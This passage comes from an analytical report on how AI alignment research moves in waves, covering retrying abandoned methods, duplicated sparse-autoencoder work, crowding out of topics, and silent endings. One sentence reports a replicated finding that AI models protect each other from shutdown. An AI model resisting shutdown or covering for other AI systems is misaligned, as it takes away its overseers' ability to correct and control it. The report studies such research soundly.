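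Researchers would then retry a random sample of the dropped methods, using current models and a fixed amount of effort for each. The sample needs to be random because people would otherwise pick methods they already believe in. If 5 of 50 methods worked, the estimated success rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. At two weeks each, the 50 trials would take about two researcher-years, or about 0.3% of the annual work of a 600-person field.

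The second trial can also miss methods that work. If it detects only half of them, 5 successes suggest that about 10 of the 50 would work. Including some methods already known to work, without telling the testers which ones, would show how many the trial misses.

The record should also separate success by the original standard from success by a new one. Influence functions do quite well by the standard that Bae's team proposed, but they still often fail in large networks by the original standard, so it would be misleading to count them simply as a revival.

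### Should a dropped method carry a condition for trying it again?

Researchers who stop working on a method often have some idea of what was missing, and writing it down takes little effort. The debate papers did this informally. The first paper suggested adding counter-arguments, which the team tried within six months without success. The attempt was still useful because it ruled out a likely explanation with little effort. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues noted that their experiments gave no direct evidence about debate as a training method, and suggested training debaters as a next step. Four of them were on the team that did this in 2026, with encouraging results. Basu's team suggested measuring the effect of removing groups of examples instead of single ones, and the 2026 controlled test removed whole sets of sentences.

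If the condition for retrying a method is vague, the method may never be ruled out. "Try again with a better model", for example, is a condition that is met every few months. A useful condition specifies a measurement and the result that would justify another trial. Elasky and colleagues come close to this with their two checks, which test whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. A team can run both before committing to a large debate experiment. For step-level rewards, a reasonable condition would be a scorer that stays accurate while a model trains against it.

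A good condition for retrying a method also saves work. If 5% of dropped methods would succeed and each retry takes two weeks, researchers who choose at random will spend an average of 40 weeks per success, even if their trials never miss a method that works. If the condition picks out a group in which 20% would succeed, the average falls to 10 weeks. Some teams won't know why their method failed, and they should say so, because a guess could lead later researchers to wait for a change that makes no difference.

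## How much of a wave is duplicated work, and is duplication waste?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much alignment research duplicates other work. The best figure from any field comes from structural biology, where about 5% of projects end in a race with another team working on the same problem. There is little reason to expect the same rate in alignment, and the rate would be hard to measure, partly because people use "duplication" to mean several things.

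### What people call duplication

The wave of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) began with a simultaneous discovery by two teams working independently. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported much the same finding in *Towards Monosemanticity* a few weeks later, too soon to have copied the first team.

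Deliberate replication is different because the second team knows about the first and repeats its experiment to check it, as in the 2026 replication of the claim that models protect each other from shutdown. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI, where researchers have little incentive to break published results. It argues that alignment researchers should make hostile replication the default, since a false sense of security could be catastrophic. A low duplication count is therefore not always a good sign, since it could mean that results are going unchecked.

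Near-identical variants are common once a wave has started. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) lists eleven follow-up works from 2024 inspired by Anthropic's SAE results. Some provided tools for other researchers, but many proposed new designs. Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer designs did not significantly improve probing.

The fourth kind is rediscovery, where researchers reinvent a method because they don't know it exists. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks, began separately with image models and turned to language in 2021. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 its researchers shared most of their work on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and many language researchers didn't know this community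 was growing. Popular guides for newcomers often started their reading lists with papers from 2021 or 2022.

When the newer community began publishing at academic conferences, language researchers complained. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again", and Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work.

Some of these complaints are more about credit than wasted effort. For example, one popular guide credited activation patching, the technique behind causal tracing, to the 2022 paper on locating and editing facts, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Someone who cites the wrong source for a technique still didn't have to invent it.

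Repeating old mistakes is a more serious problem. By 2019, language researchers had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. That was a good reason to compare any new interpretability method with a randomised version of itself, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did in 2026. If more researchers had known about the older work, such comparisons might have been routine from the start.

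Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, so they aren't neutral, but they credit the newcomers with discoveries and with making the field popular. The two communities are also separate for reasons that better reading lists won't fix. Transformer reports that when the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

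### How structural biologists' races became countable

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied researchers who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. Journals require these researchers to upload each structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive records the upload date but keeps the structure secret until release, usually two to six months later. It also groups proteins by the similarity of their amino-acid sequences.

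Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public, so the second team had finished without seeing the first team's result. In 2013, for example, a team in Irvine deposited the structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March, and a team in Leiden deposited theirs a week later. Irvine's structure came out in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden team wrote that Irvine had found an arrangement "essentially identical with ours".

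Between 1999 and 2017, 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5%, competed in 1,611 races. Each race had one winner, so only the other 1,668 projects, or 2.5%, were surplus. Both percentages understate duplication because they exclude teams that gave up before depositing anything, near-ties, and very complex proteins.

This count was possible because the question was well defined. A team usually tries to find the shape of a known protein, and 91% of the proteins were solved with X-ray crystallography. The archive also includes finished projects that never reached a journal. Hill and Stein don't think they could have made the same estimate in another field. They contrast structural biology with economics, where two papers on the minimum wage can differ so much in setting and method that the first doesn't scoop the second.

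Alignment is more like economics. Two teams can both ask whether SAE features help detect harmful requests, but use different models, data and baselines. No archive holds their results before publication, and a team that abandons its project may leave no record of it.

### Four imperfect measures for alignment

The simplest way to find duplicated work is to search papers for statements about "concurrent work". Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, used such statements to check candidate simultaneous discoveries they found from citation patterns in physics. Of 80 highly cited papers, 64 were part of a simultaneous discovery by their broad definition, but in 30 of these the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. In the other 34, the authors acknowledged independent work by someone else, for example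 by writing "Recently, we became aware of similar work".

Statements about concurrent work miss many of the closest races. Only a third of the scooped papers in Hill and Stein's data cite the winner. Among those released less than a month after the winner, fewer than 14% do. Authors can also call a paper concurrent when they had read it before finishing their own.

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied the citation method to 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference. The method produced 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year. After filtering, 162 pairs remained, and only four of them were on the same topic. Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics, perhaps because preprints let one team build on another's idea before either team's work reaches a conference.

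Huang's method would miss much of the duplication in a research wave, though. Both papers in a pair need at least three citations from other ICLR submissions, which a scooped paper may never get. The final check also rejects any pair where one paper cites the other, so an acknowledgement that Kim and colleagues accepted as evidence of simultaneous discovery would disqualify the pair.

Another approach is to have software find similar abstracts from the same few months and ask people to read them, since similar wording alone is a poor guide. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared more than 26,000 papers in eight fields with earlier work. The share of text that closely resembled recent papers was 3.1 times as high in 2025 as in 2015–2020. They think AI writing tools may have contributed. If so, a count based on wording could rise even if the research were no more repetitive.

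Many similar texts also come from the same authors. At the publisher Elsevier, a quarter of manuscripts had an earlier near-duplicate, but more than 90% of these pairs were resubmissions after a rejection, according to *How near-duplicate detection improves editors' and authors' publishing experience* (2021). *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) reports 298 pairs of worryingly similar submissions to one AI conference, all sharing at least one author. Software can remove such pairs automatically, but it is much worse at spotting rediscoveries, because the older paper may use different words and will fall outside the time window.

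Human readers need a strict rule for judging whether an idea duplicates earlier work. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), readers compare each idea with the 20 most similar earlier abstracts and decide whether any shares both its core problem and its core approach, not just its topic. If two readers disagree, a third decides without seeing their answers.

A survey could cover abandoned projects, which the other two methods can't detect. But researchers seem to overestimate their risk of being scooped. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely they thought it was that a project would be scooped between submission and publication. The average answer was 27%, compared with 3% in the archive. Only 9% of those contacted replied, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

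Of the four, only a register of work in progress could prevent duplication as well as measure it. Alignment has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, and Kirchner and colleagues observed in 2022 that the field's focus on speed had left the overall state of its research unclear. The closest thing to a register is a series of volunteer reviews. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* lists the people, approximate staffing and recent outputs of each research programme, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists programmes and papers in a public spreadsheet.

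The spreadsheet would be a good source of abstracts for a count, but researchers couldn't use it to find out that someone else started the same experiment last week. A register of work in progress would need regular updates, and people who fear being scooped might leave out their best ideas or describe them vaguely. The Protein Data Bank avoids this problem by keeping entries secret until publication, and journals require researchers to use it. Alignment journals couldn't enforce a similar requirement because so much of the work appears on forums, but funders might be able to.

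### An illustrative count

Suppose someone wants to count duplication among six SAE papers already discussed: Cunningham and colleagues (September 2023), Bricken and colleagues (October 2023), Wu and colleagues' *AxBench* (January 2025), Kantamneni and colleagues (February 2025), Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (March 2025), and Arad and colleagues (May 2025). This is only an illustration, since the papers are not a random sample and the judgements in the table stand in for those of trained readers.

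Six papers make 15 pairs, and in seven of those pairs the two papers were published within six months of each other. For each of these seven pairs, the readers check for shared authors, then compare questions, methods and findings. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) also has its judges assess methods and findings separately, which helps because two papers can reach the same conclusion in different ways.

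| Pair | Same question? | Same method? | Same finding? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Bricken | Yes | Yes | Yes | Simultaneous discovery |
| Wu, Kantamneni | Partly | Partly | Yes | Disputed |
| Wu, Smith | Partly | Partly | Yes | Disputed |
| Kantamneni, Smith | Partly | Yes | Yes | Excluded: shared authors |
| Wu, Arad | Yes | Partly | No | Follow-up |
| Kantamneni, Arad | No | No | No | Different work |
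| Smith, Arad | No | No | No | Different work |

The answer depends mostly on the two disputed pairs. If the third reader rejects both, two of the six papers (33%) duplicate each other and one (17%) is surplus. If the third reader accepts both, five papers (83%) are involved in duplication and three (50%) are surplus. Anyone publishing an estimate should therefore state whether it covers all papers involved in duplication or only the surplus ones, and report how often the readers disagreed.

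In the excluded pair, Kantamneni's and Smith's teams reached the same conclusion about SAE probes, but Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so counting them as two independent confirmations would overstate the evidence.

A real count would need far more papers. 400 abstracts make 79,800 pairs, too many to read, so software would have to choose perhaps the 20 most similar abstracts for each paper. The readers should also check a random sample of the pairs the software left out, to estimate how many duplicates it missed.

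### When repetition stops paying

A second team's result is valuable because it can expose the first team's mistakes. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a true claim passes every test. A false claim has a 20% chance of passing any one study because of an error by that team. There is also a 10% chance of a shared flaw that makes a false claim pass every study with the same set-up. The probability that a false claim passes $n$ near-identical studies is then

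$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^n$$

The table shows how much another study is worth after one, two or three positive results from the same set-up. A study with a different set-up has its own chances of a team error and a hidden flaw.

| Positive studies so far | Probability the claim is true | Chance that another near-copy exposes a false claim | Chance that a study with a different set-up does |
|---|---|---|---|
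| 1 | 78% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.5% | 9% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.5% | 7% |

Suppose each study takes two weeks, and a false claim would waste 100 weeks of other people's work if nobody caught it. A second, nearly identical study saves 11 weeks on average, far more than the two it takes. A third saves 2.5 weeks, barely more than the time spent on it, and a fourth saves only about half a week. The tenth has less than one chance in a million of exposing a mistake. But after three positive results, a study with a different set-up still saves about seven weeks.

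These numbers are invented, and a more important claim would justify more checks. But with any similar numbers, the repetition in the two 2023 SAE papers was useful. The teams used different language models, so their agreement was good evidence that the readable features didn't come from one team's code or one unusual model. It was much weaker evidence that the features were the models' real concepts, because both teams relied on the same assumptions about how models store concepts.

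Simultaneous discovery is difficult to avoid because neither team can see the other's unfinished work. Researchers have more control over near-identical variants and rediscoveries, since the earlier work is already public, so most of the avoidable waste is probably there. A newcomer can still learn how to use a method by making a near-copy, but doesn't need to present the result as a new contribution.

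Scooped teams can also save much of their work by changing direction. Hill and Stein looked separately at structural biologists who had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when another team published. They took 1.4 years longer to deposit than those scooped at a later stage. They tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does. Some used the winner's structure to help solve their own. An alignment team in the same position could try a different model or a harder test.

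Scooped teams have more reason to publish a plain confirmation if they get credit for it. The journal *PLoS Biology* has a formal policy of considering papers that confirm or extend a recently published study. Alignment conferences could adopt the same policy for the first few confirmations of an important claim, preferring those that change the set-up.

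## Do waves draw people and money away from other alignment research?

Waves almost certainly take some people from other alignment topics, but nobody has measured how many. Public data show which topics are crowded. To show crowding out, where one topic loses people, money or attention because another attracts them, we would also need to know what the people in a wave would otherwise have done.

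### What the public counts show

The best public count of staff by topic is Arb Research's 2025 review, which covers the year to the end of November. The table shows its guesses at full-time staff for seven of its roughly 70 topics.

| Topic | What researchers do | Outputs listed | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Split activations into readable features, mostly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | 44 | 50–100 |
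| Emergent misalignment | Study why training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in general | 17 | 10–50 |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical and philosophical theories of agents and goals | 10 | no estimate |
| Debate | Have AI systems argue so that a weaker judge can find the truth | 6 | no estimate |
| Assistance games | Model an AI that helps a person while unsure what the person wants | 5 | no estimate |
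| Mild optimisation | Design AI that aims for "good enough" instead of the maximum | 4 | 10–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 4 | 2–20 |

Sparse coding has eleven times as many outputs as mild optimisation, but going by the staffing guesses, it could have anywhere from the same number of people to ten times as many. Topics differ widely in how much work goes into each publication. The review lists six outputs for safeguards that run alongside a deployed model, such as filters for dangerous requests, and estimates that more than 100 people work on them. It also lists six for the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents, which has a staff of three.

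The list is also a sample and is probably biased. Arb Research spent about two hours on each topic, used only public information, and says the list mostly captures problems that people can already write papers about. Those problems are the most likely to attract a wave, so the list may exaggerate how concentrated the field is.

The counts also depend on how topics are labeled. Agent foundations has 10 outputs, but adding three closely related theory topics brings the total to 30. Some of the 44 outputs labeled sparse coding are criticisms of SAEs, including Kantamneni and colleagues' negative results.

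### What changed from 2024 to 2025

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* has about 300 links, and the 2025 edition has about 800. Arb Research says it searched harder for the 2025 edition and that the field had grown. A topic that kept the same share of the list would have about 2.7 times as many links in 2025.

| Topic | Outputs in 2024 | Expected in 2025 if it kept pace | Listed in 2025 |
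|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 17 | 45 | 44 |
| Assistance games | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Mild optimisation | 3 | 8 | 4 |

The three small topics each lost at least half of their share, as one would expect if something were crowding them out. But sparse coding didn't gain any share, so on these figures it is an unlikely cause. Other parts of the list grew faster. For example, tests of what models can and will do had become such a large category by 2025 that they got their own top-level section.

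Weak-to-strong generalisation has a more specific explanation. OpenAI's Superalignment team started the work, and the company closed the team in 2024 without naming a successor.

By contrast, the staffing guess for sparse coding rose from 10–50 people to 50–100 between the two editions, while the guess for weak-to-strong generalisation fell from 10–50 to 2–20. These ranges are too wide to support a firm conclusion. For example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* put one theory group at 1–10 people, and the group's leader replied in a comment that the right number was 2.

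The names are more informative, although the editors chose them only as examples. Emergent misalignment became a topic in 2025, and at least three of the nine people named under it appeared under other headings in the 2024 edition. Owain Evans was under evaluations, Alex Cloud under a theory of how models acquire values, and Mia Taylor under research on conflict between AI systems. So the new topic drew on people who already worked in the field. The effect on their old topics depends on who replaced them.

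Of the ten people named under sparse coding in 2024, only Leo Gao is still listed there in 2025, though several of the others continued to publish on SAEs. At least six of the ten appear under other interpretability topics, such as lie detection. If that pattern is general, people mostly move to closely related topics when a wave ends, and a topic like agent foundations is unlikely to gain many of them.

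There is even less evidence about money. The 2024 edition tried to list publicly announced funding. It found "more than $1,500" for assistance games, a topic with at least ten staff. The 2025 edition doesn't give funding totals.

### Do researchers gather where problems are easy?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth, who works on one of the small theory topics, compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He argues that they work on easy problems instead of the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives.

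Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has learned but its outputs don't reveal. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves to work on governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Everyone can see that he is producing something, even though it is hard to measure whether his work matters.

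A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 50 newcomers a year start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Each year, 20% of the people on the hard problem decide to continue, compared with 80% on the easy one. The numbers settle at

$$\frac{50}{1-0.2} \approx 63 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{50}{1-0.8} = 250$$

The easy problem ends up with four times as many people as the other, although both attracted the same number and nobody moved between them.

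Alice leaves because she is stuck, and she would have left even if debate had never existed, so this isn't crowding out. Cutting funding for Bob's topic wouldn't bring her back. If Wentworth is right, the remedy is to find people who can make progress on the hard problems, and he suggests recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD.

Wentworth adds that individual researchers also avoid hard problems. When they see the central difficulty and have no idea how to approach it, they turn to an easier version and find a reason for doing so. That may be true of some people, but it is almost impossible to test, because any reason a researcher gives can count as a rationalisation. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about other people's thinking and that this is unfair to them. He also assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and refers readers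 elsewhere for the arguments.

The 2025 counts only partly fit his account. He gives debate as an example of an easy topic, but it has fewer listed outputs than agent foundations, so being easy to start is evidently not enough to make a topic crowded.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, puts more weight on money and influence. According to Transformer, he called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right about the cause, most people working on interpretability are following the judgement of a few, so their number is much weaker evidence of its promise than if each had judged independently. Hendrycks has a stake in this, since his centre mostly works on other approaches and shares some funders with interpretability research.

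Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had less reason to be critical, also guessed that the field had invested too much in SAEs. But a topic can get too much investment without drawing any of it from other alignment research. If Anthropic hadn't hired another interpretability researcher, it might have spent the salary on making its models more capable. When a grantmaker has a fixed budget for AI safety, though, a grant for one topic leaves less for the others.

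### What a wave can add

The best reply to these criticisms is that a popular topic can bring in people who would not otherwise work on alignment. Transformer quotes Saphra and Wiegreffe on why language researchers at universities took up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Many of those researchers would probably have stayed in ordinary language research otherwise.

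The whole field is also growing, by about 20% a year according to Arb Research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it has about 600 full-time technical researchers, so growth at that rate would have added roughly 100 over the previous year. The estimated staff for sparse coding rose by at most 90 people between the two reviews, so people new to the field could in principle account for all of the increase.

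Attracting newcomers doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because other topics could use them too. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. With so many applicants, the field is probably limited by the number of mentors and places. If so, a place that goes to an SAE project is unavailable to debate or agent foundations, however many people SAEs inspired to apply.

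The balance depends on how many of a wave's researchers would otherwise have done alignment work. Call that fraction $f$, and let $v$ be the value of a person's work in the wave, where the work they would have done on another alignment topic counts as 1. If $W$ people join, the net gain is

$$W(v - f)$$

Suppose 100 people join a wave and 40 of them would otherwise have worked on other alignment topics. The wave helps alignment overall if its work is worth, per person, more than 40% as much as the work it displaced. A wave can therefore help even if its topic is worse than the alternatives, as long as it mostly attracts people from outside alignment. Nobody knows what fraction of the people in any alignment wave would otherwise have worked on other alignment topics.

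Skills that carry over to the next topic make $v$ larger. Joshua Engels, for example, helped run a study of 113 tasks whose results counted against SAEs. He also led work on how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones, one of the four weak-to-strong outputs for 2025. He later helped build probes for Google's Gemini models. The sparse coding wave seems to have trained at least one person who then contributed to a neglected topic. Such examples are easy to find and don't show what is typical.

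Tractable problems may also deserve most of the effort, as Wentworth concedes. Suppose the value of a topic's results grows with the square root of the number of people on it, so that each additional person contributes less than the one before. If one topic yields twice as much as another for the same staff, the best split of 100 people is 80 and 20. A split of 95 and 5 loses only about 3% of the total value, but putting all 100 on the more productive topic loses about 11%. On these assumptions, a lopsided field loses little value until a topic is almost deserted. The exact figures depend on the square root, but the first few people on a topic often contribute the most, so funders should probably worry more about topics with one or two people left than about the 44 outputs at the top of the list.

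### Evidence from other sciences

Large fields can neglect new ideas even when nobody changes topic, because readers have limited attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected that readers with too many papers to read would rely on famous papers to make sense of the others, and that new ideas would keep one another from spreading if they arrived too quickly.

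The data fit both expectations. In a subject with 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changes a lot from one year to the next, with a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.74 in a subject with 100,000 papers a year. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the subject published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

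Chu and Evans also counted disruptive papers, which later researchers tend to cite without citing the earlier work behind them. These made up 49% of papers in a subject with 1,000 papers a year, but 13% in one with 100,000.

They acknowledge they can't rule out other causes. Fields grow as they age, and an older field may have settled on its main ideas for good reasons. Field size was still a significant predictor after they controlled for time, but this doesn't show that size was the cause.

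Chu and Evans's finding may not apply to alignment at its present size. They found high turnover in fields with 1,000 papers a year, and even the generous 2025 review has only about 800 links. New ideas can still get noticed, since emergent misalignment went from a first paper to 17 listed outputs within a year. An alignment paper is more likely to be overlooked if it has to compete for readers in machine learning as a whole, because artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in their study.

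In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how biomedical scientists responded to grants that the US National Institutes of Health reserved for particular subjects. He found that it takes a lot of money to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. Waves can probably draw established researchers away from their topics more easily in alignment, because alignment experiments are quick to set up, whereas a biologist who changes topic may have to give up equipment and years of specialised training. For the same reason, alignment researchers can return to their old topics more easily.

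COVID-19 is the clearest example of a sudden topic displacing others. Massimo Riccaboni and Luca Verginer (2022) compared life-science publications before and after the pandemic began. Output on subjects related to COVID-19 rose more than sixfold on average, while output on unrelated subjects fell by 10% to 12%. Some of that fall must have come from closed laboratories and interrupted clinical trials rather than from scientists switching to the virus. An alignment wave doesn't close laboratories, so the figure is a poor guide to how much other research it would displace.

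### What comparison would show crowding out?

Riccaboni and Verginer's approach would still work for alignment, and emergent misalignment would be a good test case because research on it began abruptly, with one paper in February 2025. A study could group everyone who published alignment research in 2024 by how easily they could join the new topic. People who already trained and tested language models could switch within days, while most theorists could not. The study would then compare how much work each group did on its earlier topics before and after February 2025.

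Suppose the first group's work on its earlier topics falls from 100 researcher-months to 85, while the theorists' rises from 100 to 105. The estimate of crowding out is the difference between the two changes:

$$(85 - 100) - (105 - 100) = -20$$

That would mean a loss of 20 researcher-months if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. This assumption would be more believable if the groups had moved in parallel for a few years before the wave. The study should count time instead of papers, because otherwise a switch to a topic where papers take less time to produce would look like an increase in effort.

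Tracking established researchers would miss newcomers, but a programme like MATS could compare the topics its applicants asked for with the projects they got, and check what happened to those who narrowly missed a place on a popular topic. If most of them moved to another alignment topic rather than to jobs outside alignment, $f$ is high and the wave is mainly competing with the rest of the field; if most left alignment, $f$ is low. Funders could likewise track applicants whose grants they narrowly rejected.

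Funders and training programmes already have most of these records, but outsiders can't see them. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition of the review, opened with the point that nobody can improve an allocation of resources without knowing the current one. Two editions later, the public still has only rough guesses at how many people work on each topic and hardly any figures for its cost.

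## Do waves end in published negative results or in silence?

Some alignment researchers have announced that a line of work failed, but there are many signs that other lines of work ended without any announcement. Nobody has counted how often each happens. Some methods that seem to have been abandoned are still in use, either as routine tools or under a new name.

### What missing failures do to the record

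People who arrive after a wave can learn only from what its participants wrote down. Suppose 20 teams try a useless method, and it seems to succeed twice by chance. If every team publishes, readers see a success rate of 10%. If both successes but only a fifth of the 18 failures appear, readers see

$$\frac{2}{2 + 0.2 \times 18} \approx 36\%$$

| Share of failures published | Success rate that readers see |
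|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| Half | 18% |
| A fifth | 36% |
| A tenth | 53% |
| None | 100% |

Unpublished failures can change a reader's conclusion much more than the table suggests. Suppose a working method would succeed in half of all trials, and the reader initially gives this method a 50% chance of working. After seeing two successes and four failures, the reader should raise that to about 70%. With all 20 results, it would fall below 0.1%. This can happen without misconduct, since each team with a failure may have had better uses for its time than writing it up.

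A reader who knew the share of failures that go unpublished could correct for it, but that share is exactly what silence hides.

### Signs of silence

In the 2023 edition of the shallow review of alignment research, Gavin and others complained that the field has "nearly no ratchet", meaning that little stops it from losing what it has learned. They wrote that there was no common knowledge of what people had abandoned or renamed, or why, and that the active research programmes had "changed completely" in the five years since Gavin entered the field. One example is the review's own mention of the "defunct harmlessness finetunes" of the research group Redwood. An explanation of why that work ended may exist somewhere, but a newcomer would have to know to look for it.

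Arb Research has since added a "graveyard" of inactive work to the review. The 2025 entries include half of Meta's research lab FAIR and the science of evals. A separate list covers groups that are still active but had no public safety output that year, such as Conjecture with its "cognitive software". An outsider can't tell whether those groups have failed, are working privately, or are working on a product.

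In February 2025, about 17 months after the wave of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) began, Kantamneni and colleagues remarked on how few negative results there were. They knew of only two papers in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, and listed three in which SAEs had helped. If all successes but only a fifth of failures were published, the full count would be three successes and ten failures, a success rate of 23% instead of 60%. Another likely reason for the shortage is that most SAE researchers were working on reconstruction scores, so few had run a practical test that could fail.

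A result can also be public and still go unnoticed. In 2023, participants in the MATS training programme found that the direction a linear probe learns is good for classifying text but useless for steering a model. Subtracting the average activations of one class from those of the other gave a direction that worked well for both tasks. One of the participants commented on Smith and colleagues' post on SAEs that these findings appeared only as Figure 12 in a long paper on another subject, and probably should have had their own paper. *AxBench* found the same pattern in 2025, when the difference between averages beat both linear probes and SAEs at steering.

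Companies also filter research before publication. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. The employee said this affected which projects people took on, because there was little point in working hard on something they might not get permission to publish. Projects avoided for this reason leave no unpublished study to find.

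This anonymous testimony is about one company and concerns results that make the company or its products look bad. A failed interpretability method rarely does that, so company review more plausibly explains missing studies of weak safeguards than missing studies of weak research methods. Google DeepMind, for example, published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders.

### Three public endings

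In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit and one of the oldest alignment groups, began a largely private research programme that became its main focus for several years. MIRI wanted to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the process of small repeated adjustments that trains today's neural networks.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. A year earlier, MIRI had reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. Soares didn't know whether the cause of the failure was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He thought the work was going too slowly given how soon very capable AI might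 arrive. Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some stayed to try to rescue the project.

That is an unusually frank account of a decision, but it contains almost nothing about the research. Someone with a similar idea learns that a well-funded team lost hope after more than three years, but not which approaches the team tried or where each one got stuck, so they can't judge how likely the team was to succeed if the idea was sound.

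EleutherAI's work on a successor to contrast-consistent search (a method for extracting a model's knowledge without labels) ended in a published negative result. The successor did little better than simple alternatives. The team published its method, test and scores, so another group can repeat the test and see whether a new idea does better.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind disclosed the most. They published their results, their reasons for giving SAEs a lower priority, and the topics they would work on instead. They also said they could return to SAEs if they saw an especially important and tractable question about them, or real progress on the main defects. They included findings too small for a paper of their own, which can save others from repeating the experiments. For example, resetting some of an SAE's features before giving it extra training on chat data made no significant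 difference to the probes, and neither did adding the probe's own training prompts to that data.

The team described the post as a set of "snippets" that it didn't think suitable for a paper. LessWrong, where it appeared, then added it to its curated posts. The editor praised it for reporting negative results and for explaining a change of direction without exaggerating how much the team had changed its mind. So researchers can gain some credit for admitting a failure, but this team was already prominent and was writing about the most popular method in interpretability, and a student whose small project failed can't count on the same reception.

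### Methods that live on

A line of work fades silently when it ends and nobody publicly explains what was tried and why it stopped. Silent fading is easy to confuse with absorption, in which a method survives under another name or as a routine tool.

Linear probes are a clear case of absorption. A paper that mainly shows probes can read something from a model's activations is no longer very novel, but Google uses probes to monitor its Gemini models for misuse. The same may be happening to SAEs. Smith and colleagues had used them to find faults in their own data, and wanted to keep them as a tool for investigating strange behaviour. One member of the team compared them to clustering algorithms, which researchers use for a first look at data without believing that the resulting groups are the only correct ones.

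Renaming makes an approach harder to follow. The 2023 review lists "externalised reasoning oversight" at Anthropic, with two named researchers. The idea was to make models reason in readable language and then check that reasoning for danger. The 2025 edition has no entry with that name, but it lists 17 outputs under "chain of thought monitoring", which covers much the same idea. Someone who searched only for the old name could miss this growth and conclude that researchers had abandoned the approach.

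Researchers seldom name routine tools in paper titles, so checking the methods sections of recent papers as well helps distinguish methods that were absorbed into routine use from those that faded. Absorption can also hide a method's failure to achieve its original purpose, as when a method that was supposed to reveal all of a model's concepts survives as a tool for cleaning datasets.

### How to classify endings

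A study of how waves end should record what happened to the method separately from what the people involved published about it, because a single label such as "ended in failure" would mix the two up. Silent fading means that researchers dropped the method and published no explanation.

The 2023 review would be a good source for the sample. Gavin included every research programme he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on, so he didn't choose programmes by how they ended. Two people could independently follow each programme forward, keep those with a clear rise and fall in papers, and count a programme as dropped after a year without new work.

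The table applies the scheme to six cases. Only the first three involved many separate groups. The other three were smaller programmes, included to show how the codes work.

| Work | What happened to it | What the people involved published | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs for detecting known concepts | Dropped for this purpose, kept for exploration | Methods, results and reasons | Negative result, then absorption |
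| Contrast-consistent search | Replaced by successors | Methods and results | Negative result |
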